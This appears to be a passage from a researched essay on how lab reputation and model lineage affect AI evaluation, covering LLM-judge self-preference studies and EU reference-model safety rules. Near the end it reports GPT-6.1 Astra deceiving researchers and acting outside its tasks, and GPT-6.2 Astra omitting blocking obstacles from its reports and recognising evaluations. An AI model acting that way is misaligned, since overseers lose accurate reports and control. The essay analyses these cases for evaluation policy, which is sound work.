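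Evaluators also need access. Some organisations can't use servers based in China, so it's harder for them to test a Chinese model unless they can download it or find another host. Chatbot Arena may have to retire a model when its developer stops offering it online. Price matters too. Expensive models cost more to test, and Arena's policy allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if more than three developers offered better ones for the same price or less.

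Developers also influence coverage by deciding how many versions to submit and which scores to publish. They can leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that developers often report newer models' scores on different benchmarks from those used for older models, which leaves gaps in the table even for famous labs.

A lab's reputation can affect how much its models get tested through some of these causes. Users ask for models they have heard of, and researchers expect their readers to want comparisons with those models. An evaluator who responds to that demand may have no opinion about which lab is better, but the little-known lab still gets fewer tests. Not every gap means a model has been tested too little, because for most of the 22,235 models in *Every Eval Ever*, another test probably wouldn't change anyone's choice.

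A researcher could isolate the effect of reputation by matching models from famous and obscure labs on release date, price, access and early scores, then counting how many independent evaluators tested each one over the next month. If fewer evaluators still tested the obscure labs' models, they would probably be responding to the lab's name. None of the studies of Chatbot Arena or public score tables described here makes that comparison.

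### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro

Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for phones and electric cars, released its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on September 21, 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports on its *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page that the model scored 46 on an index of ten evaluations and ranked first among 114 large open-weight models. The median score was 18.

The score was public no more than about a day and a half after the release. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reported it at 6:30 p.m. Pacific time on September 21, when it was already the next morning in China. DeepSeek's V4.1 Pro, from a lab much better known for AI, scored 36.

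More results followed within about three weeks. According to 华商网's *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model ranked first among open models in tests of coding and cybersecurity and in a ranking based on real users' tasks, and second in a test of interactive 3D design. Xiaomi announced these results itself, so they may not include its worst ones.

A company from outside the usual group of AI labs can therefore get independent tests quickly. But MiMo was no longer an unknown family by September. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed the earlier MiMo-V2-Pro tenth on its overall leaderboard. Xiaomi quoted a ranking from the firm when it announced that model, so the testing must have begun before the public release. Xiaomi also made V2.6-Pro free to download and cheap to use online, which removed two other obstacles to testing. An excellent first model from a small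 lab would better show whether evaluators overlook unfamiliar names.

Franzen called the September result "a surprising upset", but Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had reported in April that Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo V2.5 Pro, was tied for first among open-weight models. It scored 54 on the index version then in use, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released the same week, scored 52. The two models were roughly comparable, as both were new, Chinese, openly available and about equally strong. DeepSeek's model was in the BenchPress table by May. None of the table's 84 models came from Xiaomi, so MiMo V2.5 Pro either was never in the original collection or had too few usable scores to stay in. Xiaomi may have published fewer scores than DeepSeek, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos had also started their search with DeepSeek's model.

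## Judging models with the name hidden or shown

Six months before releasing MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi let developers try an earlier model without telling them who made it. Several other companies also released models anonymously in 2026. If people judge a model by its family, hiding the family should change what they think of it, so these releases look like a natural experiment. Researchers have also run controlled experiments in which people or AI systems judge the same work under different names.

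### Models with code names

OpenRouter, a website that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface, sometimes lists a new model under a code name. According to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, Pony Alpha appeared in February and turned out to be an early version of GLM-5, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha, which appeared in March, was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. Elephant Alpha, which appeared in April, came from Ant Group. OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have also tested models this way.

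OpenRouter's co-founder Alex Atallah has said that one purpose of hiding a model's developer is to see how people use and rate the model without knowing who made it. The article also gives a commercial reason. Developers outside China have heard of many Chinese labs but never tried their models, and they may try a free anonymous model that they would ignore under the lab's name. If so, these companies think that fewer people test their models when the lab is named, a kind of neglect that can't be proved from public score tables.

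The article gives no usage figures for Pony Alpha or Hunter Alpha and doesn't describe what users guessed about them. More information is available about Ox Alpha, which appeared on August 20.

### Guessing who made Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha was free, accepted text, images and video, and could take in about a million tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text) at once. 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) reported that users had two main theories by the next evening. Some suspected Xiaomi, partly because of Hunter Alpha. More suspected Z.ai, because one user had run 11 tests of how Ox Alpha splits text, and it matched Z.ai's GLM models on all 11. No other company's models matched on more than four. In one test with numbers, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens, while DeepSeek's model used 98.

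A third theory was that the model was a new Gemini from Google. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a blog post by the marketing firm DEJAN, says many people suspected this after several Google employees posted vague hints. DEJAN then analysed the model's output and also concluded that it was GLM.

Z.ai confirmed on August 26 that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026). By then the model was very popular. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) puts its use at more than 340 million calls in one week, the most of any model on OpenRouter. (A call is one request to the model, and a single coding job can make hundreds.)

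Early test results were also flattering. In one widely shared test, Ox Alpha passed about eight of ten software tasks, more than several famous models did. A later test with more tasks put its pass rate at about 63%. The two results are compatible, because a model that passes 63% of tasks in the long run would pass at least eight of ten about 22% of the time. Users who relied on the ten-task test made the same mistake as evaluators who gather too few signals, though here the mistake favoured the model.

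Another tester, Serafim Batzoglou, needed 551 calls to get 87 usable answers from Ox Alpha on a reasoning benchmark, because many calls returned errors or nothing. Batzoglou couldn't tell whether the errors came from the model or from OpenRouter's connection to it. Ox Alpha ranked behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Why Ox Alpha's popularity proves little

We don't know whether developers liked Ox Alpha because they couldn't hold its family against it, since nobody offered the same model openly labelled GLM at the same time and price. Ox Alpha was free, and people use free models more. The mystery also attracted attention, and users tried the model partly to work out who had made it.

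Anonymity may also have put some people off. In *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026), Constantin reported that the unnamed provider kept every prompt. A developer quoted by 极客公园 said that companies can't easily run confidential code through a model from an unknown source, and that the model might be gone before they got permission. So the people who tried Ox Alpha were probably not typical buyers.

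The model's family wasn't secret for long, either. The theory that it was a GLM model was in the news a day after the release, so most of that week's calls probably came from people who could have read it.

Comparing use before and after August 26 wouldn't isolate the effect of the name. When Z.ai revealed the model's identity, it also ended the free preview and let anyone download the model, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). If calls to the model fell afterwards, the cause could be the new price or people running their own copies. OpenRouter could run a much better test by listing one model at the same price under its real name for half of its users and under a code name for the rest.

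### People who use the same model under different names

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues controlled both the model people used and what they believed about it. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific and gave each one a GPT or Claude model of low, middle or high ability. Before using it, participants saw a page introducing a model from the same family. The page described the actual model for a third of them, a better model for another third and a worse one for the rest. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5.

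Before using the model, participants who expected a better one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. They then used it to recreate a picture, write a job-application message and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. Both groups' ratings became more accurate afterwards, but the gap didn't fully close, even though two thirds of the first group had the weakest model in the family and two thirds of the second had the strongest.

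Each step up in the real model's ability raised the quality of the finished work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description (from worse to accurate to better) raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance, but a modest effect is also possible because the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. GPT-5 scored the work and agreed only weakly with human raters, although the human raters agreed just as weakly with each other.

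When a company asks staff about a new model, their answers may therefore partly reflect what they had heard about it. Scoring the work they produce with it would be more reliable. But Morabito and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the name, because the introductory page also showed the model's release year and ratings for reasoning, speed and creativity. They also tested only the effect of believing that a model is GPT-5 instead of GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people think a Claude model is a GPT model, or that an unknown lab made it.

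Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, changed the developer's country instead. They told 403 American adults that they would talk to a new model from either an American company or a Chinese one. The names, DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI, were invented, and everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over three rounds, the model argued against the participant's opinion on government surveillance or social media.

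On a 100-point scale, participants moved about 10 points towards the model's side on average, and the model's supposed country of origin made no detectable difference. Before the conversation, they rated the two models as equally competent but were slightly less willing to believe that the Chinese one was honest and cared about users, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

This is mild evidence against the idea that Americans assume Chinese models are less capable. Because the companies were fictional, participants had no past models to judge them by. This helps isolate the effect of country but leaves out the reputation of real labs. People can also be persuaded by a model they wouldn't rate highly or choose to buy.

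Participants in the 2026 experiment *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* rated the quality of written advice higher when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI, again by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Overall, though, they rated the AI's advice higher than human advice. Labels can clearly affect how people rate writing, but this experiment didn't compare one AI model's name with another's.

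### Reputation and a judge's own style

Many benchmarks now use a language model to score other models' answers. Such a judge might favour a famous lab's name, but it might also favour its own answers. If Claude gives high marks to text labelled "Claude", the text may be good, or its style may score well because it resembles Claude's own. Claude may also favour work it identifies as its own, or it may have learned from its training data that Claude models are good, in which case other companies' judges could have learned this too.

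Researchers can separate these by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The judge: the answer's own model or another one | The answer, with names hidden | Liking for its own style |
| The label: "your own" or "another model's" | The answer and the judge | Kindness to work it believes is its own |
| The label: one rival's name or another's | The answer and the judge | Reputation |

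The first comparison needs an adjustment for judges that are stricter than others, for example by using rankings instead of scores.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf et al., 2025), an early experiment, labelled blog posts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with the models' names, sometimes incorrectly. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels and 60% with correct ones. Either reputation or self-preference could explain that increase. But Gemini's preference for posts labelled as Claude's also rose, from 11% to 51% in one comparison, which self-preference would not explain. This looks like an effect of reputation, at least among the models of 2025.

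*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) found that showing models' names had almost no effect on how AI judges marked factual answers. On questions of preference, judges from different countries favoured the same author, which the paper attributes to the reputation of established models. Several other differences it describes were not statistically significant.

### When a judge believes the work is its own

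In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge choices instead of text, to remove the effects of both reputation and writing style. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 that would work best together. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

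With authorship hidden, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so its high scores for them may have been accurate. The researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that used only two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every quality. The average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

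In the second part, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as "another language model", so half of the labels were false. This produced 4,800 judgements.

The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had actually made the selection. True authorship made a difference of only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and didn't change the rest, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as someone else's, and six judges did both. A judge that knows which of two entries is its own could therefore rank that entry first even when the other is up to about 0.4 points better.

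Choosing story ingredients is an unusual task, so Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10. It made proposals seem more novel but slightly less feasible.

No label named a model, so reputation can't explain these results, and they don't show whether judges underrate a little-known lab more than a famous one.

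### The same document with a different filename

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tests whether ratings of the same text change when the filename includes a real name. Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four unpublished documents from 0 to 10. He had written the documents himself, so that no judge could recognize its own style. The filename was either plain or ended in "from_Claude", "from_ChatGPT", "from_Gemini" or one of two human names. Each judge rated every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 ratings in all.

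He then had models from the same three companies write 90 texts on set topics and collected another 25,920 ratings. This second experiment could measure how much a judge liked its own family's writing when the filename gave nothing away. The table shows the average effects in points out of 10:

| Judge | Rival AI's name instead of none (human text) | Own name instead of a rival's (human text) | Own family's writing, no name | Own name instead of a rival's (own family's text) |
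|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.28 | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.18 | +0.05 | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The writing affected scores more than the name on it. Gemini scored its own family's unlabelled texts about half a point higher than its general strictness and other judges' scores would predict. Labelling them with Gemini's name instead of a rival's raised their scores by another 0.16 points. Claude Sonnet marked its own family's writing down.

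The second column mixes self-preference with reputation, but averaging it over the three judges removes any effect of reputation that they share. Each company's name counts once as the judge's own and twice, at half weight, as a rival's, so a bonus that every judge gives to "Claude" cancels out. The average is −0.03 points, which means the judges had no general preference for their own names on human-written text. The same calculation for the last column gives +0.06.

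The effects on some documents were much larger than these averages. Claude Sonnet rated a book extract 0.56 points lower when it carried Sonnet's own name than when it carried a rival's, but rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Popov estimates that less than a fifth of the variation caused by labels was consistent across documents for Sonnet, compared with roughly 60% for the other two judges. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct Sonnet's ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for each name.

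The label's effect also depended on how the judge received the file. In the main experiment, where the filename was part of the prompt, labelling the exam answer as Claude's raised Sonnet's average rating from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov uploaded the file instead, the same label lowered the rating from 4.77 to 4.49.

Most of the effects in the table are below 0.3 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. However, all ratings of the human-written texts fell between 2.5 and 6.8, and leading models often score close together. A label that shifts a rating by 0.2 points can change the order of two models that are 0.1 points apart, but not when one model is clearly better.

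### Showing names in a medical ranking

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested how seeing the model's name on every answer affects judges' rankings. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown without names and in random order.

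The researchers measured self-preference as:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive number means that the model puts its own answer closer to first place than the other judges do. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also put Opus's answers at about second place on average, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest self-preference, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it put its own answers at 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at 4.7.

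All eight judges preferred their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. For 200 of the questions, the researchers then showed the same judges the same answers with the models' names attached. Self-preference on those questions fell from 1.24 places to 1.15 (the margin of error for the drop is 0.04 to 0.15 places). Seven of the eight judges became slightly less biased, but the change was statistically clear only for Claude Opus 5.

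Hiding the names doesn't make a judge impartial, because more than 90% of the bias doesn't come from seeing them. Ansari and colleagues think judges respond to style, formatting and ways of reasoning. This fits Popov's results. It may also explain why Chae and colleagues, whose judges had no writing to recognize, found no self-preference with names hidden.

It's less clear why "your own selection" raised scores when a judge's real name did not. A model may not connect a product name with itself, or it may recognize the name and avoid favoring itself. None of the three experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

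The medical experiment also doesn't show whether a family's reputation affects how judges rank its answers. Suppose seeing the name "Qwen" made all eight judges move an answer down one place. The rank from Qwen's own judge and the average from the others would change equally, so the measured self-preference would stay the same. To find a shared prejudice against a family, researchers would have to compare each model's average rank with names hidden and with names shown.

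Judges in the experiment did rank the two answers from their own family higher than judges from other families did, though, by an average of 1.27 places. The researchers point out that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family. The two effects can be estimated by combining this average with the figure of 1.22, if all judges count equally in both. By that estimate, a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and its sibling ranked them about 1.2 places higher.

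If that is right, using GPT-5.6 Terra to judge GPT-5.6 Sol is almost as bad as letting Sol judge itself, even with the names removed. An evaluator would do better to use judges from several other labs. But the GPT-5.6 models might also share a correct standard for good medical answers. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so nobody yet knows which judges were right.

### The experiment that is missing

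In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how much the judge saw. Morabito and colleagues let participants send the model as many messages as they liked but told them to spend at least five minutes on each task, so nobody judged the model without trying it. In the hiring experiment, the largest losses came from evaluators who could choose how much information to buy about a candidate and bought little or none. The closest replication with AI models would let evaluators decide how many of a model's results to look at before judging it. None of the experiments on AI evaluation considered here did this, or had people rate one fixed answer under the names of different real models, though such studies may exist.

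The most closely related study is *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), in which 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The students could see the models' names and chose which two to compare, based on familiarity, past experience or preference. They couldn't choose how much evidence to see about each model, and there was no group with hidden names, so the study can't show whether a familiar name led anyone to test too little.

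A proper replication wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could choose models that have already answered thousands of benchmark questions, so that they know which models meet a given standard. They would tell evaluators what share of each lab's models meet it, then sell them the results of individual questions for a few cents each. Half the evaluators would have to look at a fixed number of results, like the compulsory group in the hiring experiment.

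The researchers would also show the lab's real name to half of each group and call it "Lab A" or "Lab B" for the rest. Everyone would already know the lab's average, so any difference between the two halves would come from what people believe about the lab beyond its record. If evaluators bought fewer results for little-known labs only when they saw the names, that would be direct evidence that reputation reduces testing. If they bought too few with or without the names, the problem would be the one Coffman and colleagues found, and hiding the names wouldn't solve it.

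## Safety assessments carried over from a related model

An evaluator who skips a test because of a model's family usually leaves no record of the decision. But some safety testing rules let a developer test a new model less if it is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. Because the conditions are written down, readers can check whether they require enough evidence about the new model itself.

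### Reference models in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means that the models are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. These companies can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

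Before releasing a model, a signatory has to evaluate it, estimate how likely and severe the harm could be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators, but can skip this step if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the second case, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must also have the model's safety report. The company must know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

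The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can also disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other good reason, that would lead it to expect a materially higher risk.

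The comparison covers one risk at a time. Suppose a company makes a small version of a large model that it has already assessed, then trains the small one heavily on hacking tasks. The small model might count as similarly safe when it comes to biological attacks but still need outside testing for cyberattacks. Each comparison also covers only one version of each model, so a version with extra tools or weaker safeguards needs a separate comparison.

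Under these conditions, the company has to run benchmarks on the new model and can't rely on its family alone, the way some evaluators in the hiring experiment relied on the group average. The reference model can be another company's, but only if the signatory has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the trained network.

Still, the code favours developers with a history, because it assumes that a company knows enough about every model it has built. A new lab will often have no suitable reference model and will need outside evaluators for its first model, while an established lab may not need them for a later one. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, established labs' models got more of the testing.

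### What a company can skip

A successful comparison mainly removes checks by outsiders:

| Duty | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have outside experts evaluate the model before release | Can skip for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Can skip for that risk |
| Update the safety reports on its most capable models every six months | Can skip if the model qualifies for every risk the company identified |
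| Publish a summary of the model's safety report | Can skip |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Can skip if all its models qualify |
| Run its own evaluations and decide whether the risk is acceptable | Must still do |
| Send the AI Office a safety report | Must still do, and must justify the comparison |

The new model therefore still gets tested, but only by the company that wants to release it. Other researchers may not be able to check the comparison because the company doesn't have to publish a summary, which leaves the AI Office as the main outside check.

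Under another provision, companies don't have to follow the code's rules against theft for a model that is less capable than at least one publicly downloadable model, whoever developed it. This makes sense if theft is the only concern, because a thief could download the better model instead.

A signatory may also have to revise its model's safety report after a serious incident involving another model with similar abilities and tendencies. If a reference model stops qualifying, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the testing it skipped, but it must act sooner if it finds that the newer model's own risks are unacceptable.

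### Where the comparison is weak

Random error makes the benchmark condition hard to apply. Suppose a company compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks with independent errors. The new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so it would score no higher on any of them only about once in 1,000 tries. If the company allowed a margin as large as the typical error in the difference between two scores, the new model would pass 18% of the time. Doubling the margin would raise that to 79%, but a model that really was better by one typical error on every benchmark would then pass 18% of the time.

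The code calls for companies to leave a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify its size. Longer benchmarks would reduce the error enough to make a narrow margin workable.

Small gains can also accumulate. Once a company has completed the assessment of a similarly safe model and sent in its report, that model can become the reference for the next one. If ten successive releases each gain one point on a test of a dangerous skill, and the company considers each gain minor, the last model will be ten points above the original reference. The company has to find the risk acceptable every time, but it might not have used outside evaluators since the first model. Comparing each release with the last model that outsiders evaluated would be safer, but the conditions don't require it.

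Outsiders may not have evaluated the first model either, because models released before July 2025 can serve as references without the code's assessment. This exemption matters less over time, since fewer new models score as low as those older ones.

The benchmark condition is also better suited to abilities than to conduct. A company can measure how well a model writes malicious software, but it's harder to find out whether the model will deceive its users when a task goes badly. Differences in conduct are mainly covered by the third condition, which applies only to differences the company knows about and so misses any it hasn't looked for. The code does require the company's own evaluations to cover tendencies and to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but these evaluations could miss something outsiders would have found.

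### Training compute as a substitute for measured ability

The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which EU law identifies partly by training compute. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold.

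The threshold groups models by compute regardless of who made them, but like a family average, it can be wrong for atypical models. Mertens and colleagues found that some models perform much better than others trained with the same compute. The threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. After a 7.5-fold improvement, like the one they measured across the industry, a developer could use about 1.3 × 10^24 calculations to match a model that once took 10^25, and the presumption wouldn't apply to the new model.

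In a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the lawmakers call compute "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's ability and say the threshold should change as technology does. The compute counted toward the threshold includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay under it by counting only the main training run.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter were more worried about covering too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, most of which would no longer be among the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of ability and giving companies a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

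A company can already contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition that triggers the presumption, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so evidence about the individual model can override the presumption.

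A model below the compute threshold can also have systemic risk. The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, however little compute the training took. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. A company with new, objective and detailed reasons can later ask the Commission to reassess a designation, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52*.

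The two kinds of mistake probably don't get equal attention. A company whose weak model is above the compute threshold has a reason to object, because a successful objection would free it from the extra duties. A very capable model below the threshold may go unnoticed unless its developer reports it or somebody else tests it. Using the threshold to trigger testing does little harm, but it can do a lot of harm if people take a low compute figure as proof that a model is safe.

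The European Commission's guidelines also use lineage, treating a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one. This carries over the legal category and its basic duties, but not any finding that the larger model was safe.

### The law in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act, but the Act's official text as of 27 July still has the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

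A company that follows the code's reference-model provisions could still be breaking the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company complies. The Commission hadn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models. The code also states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

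The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Both the threshold and the reference-model comparison rely on such claims.

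### Two system cards from 2025

Developers also carry results over under their own policies, and they sometimes explain why in a system card, their report on a model's safety tests. Anthropic's system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) relies on the full assessment of Claude Opus 4, released that May. Anthropic's policy at the time required a new full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to be fully assessed. This meant either an improvement equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute, or six months' worth of further training and better techniques for using the model. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.1 met neither condition.

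Anthropic still ran automated tests for dangerous abilities, checked how Opus 4.1 handled harmful requests and kept the stricter safeguards introduced for Opus 4. Its policy allowed larger gains between full assessments than the EU code does. But under the code, small improvements could build up indefinitely without a new full assessment. Anthropic's policy prevented this by measuring gains from the last fully assessed model.

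In its system card addendum for GPT-5.1 (November 2025), OpenAI carried over GPT-5's "High" rating for biological and chemical risk and applied the same safeguards. For hacking and AI self-improvement, where GPT-5 was rated below "High", OpenAI tested near-final versions of GPT-5.1 and concluded that they were also below that level.

Carrying over a finding that a model is dangerous is safer than carrying over a finding that it is safe. If GPT-5.1 was less dangerous than GPT-5, treating it as equally dangerous led to unnecessary safeguards and some refused requests from legitimate biologists. If a company wrongly assumes that a new model is as safe as the old one, it may release a dangerous model with too little protection.

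### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Closely related OpenAI models from 2026 show how much conduct can change from one version to the next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model.

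OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it was more likely to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

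Assuming in September that GPT-6.1 would behave like GPT-6 would have been wrong. The same assumption about GPT-6.2 would have been roughly right on most tests, but judging GPT-6.2 by GPT-6.1 would have made the newer model look worse than it was. All three models had the same developer and product line, so only testing each model could show which predictions were right.

Three models are too few to show how often models from the same family differ this much. OpenAI may also have changed its training in response to the failure it found in GPT-6.1, which would partly explain GPT-6.2's better results.

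GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 might also behave differently despite their similar scores. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Similar scores are then weaker evidence of similar behaviour, and a rule that compares related models by their scores would not detect the problem.

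The EU's provisions would not necessarily have let GPT-6.1 through. It was much better than GPT-6 at working alone, so it would probably have scored higher on benchmarks relevant to loss of control, and OpenAI knew from its own tests how the model behaved. The case is stronger evidence against the informal assumption that the next version of a well-behaved model will also behave well than against the provisions.

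### When carrying a result over makes sense

External safety testing requires scarce experts and costs far more than an ordinary benchmark, so repeating it for every minor release would be wasteful. Skipping it is easiest to justify for a smaller model that is weaker at everything relevant to a particular misuse. If a large model can't give useful help with making a biological weapon, a smaller version that knows less biology and plans less well is unlikely to either.

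That argument depends on the relevant skills, and overall ability doesn't reliably predict them, as the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 showed. A small model trained specifically on security code could be better at hacking than a larger model in the same family that scores higher on almost every other test.

A weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved. It may be easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards, or more likely to delete the wrong files because it misunderstands an instruction. It could do less damage than a stronger model with the same faults, but its developer would have to test its behavior to know whether it has them.

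Under the value-of-information rule, testing a model is worthwhile if it prevents more damage on average than it costs. In an invented example, outside testing costs $1 million and catches 80% of unacceptable models, and releasing an unacceptable model does $100 million of damage. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is unacceptable exceeds 1.25%. For a smaller sibling with a 0.1% chance, testing would prevent an average of only $80,000 of damage, so skipping the testing makes sense, but for a more capable successor with a 5% chance, it would prevent an average of $4 million.

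But suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage. Testing would then be worthwhile for the developer only if the chance exceeded 12.5%, so it would prefer to skip the test in both cases. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let developers alone decide when a sibling's result is close enough. The evaluators in the hiring experiment may have faced a similar conflict.

Safety testers are looking for the few worst models, and a family that scores very well on average can still include one that nobody should release.

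### A written rule or a habit

A company using the EU code does less testing, but it has to name a reference model, test the new model against it and justify the comparison to the AI Office. An evaluator who thinks "this lab's models are always fine" also tests less, but does none of these things and so gives others no way to find a mistake.

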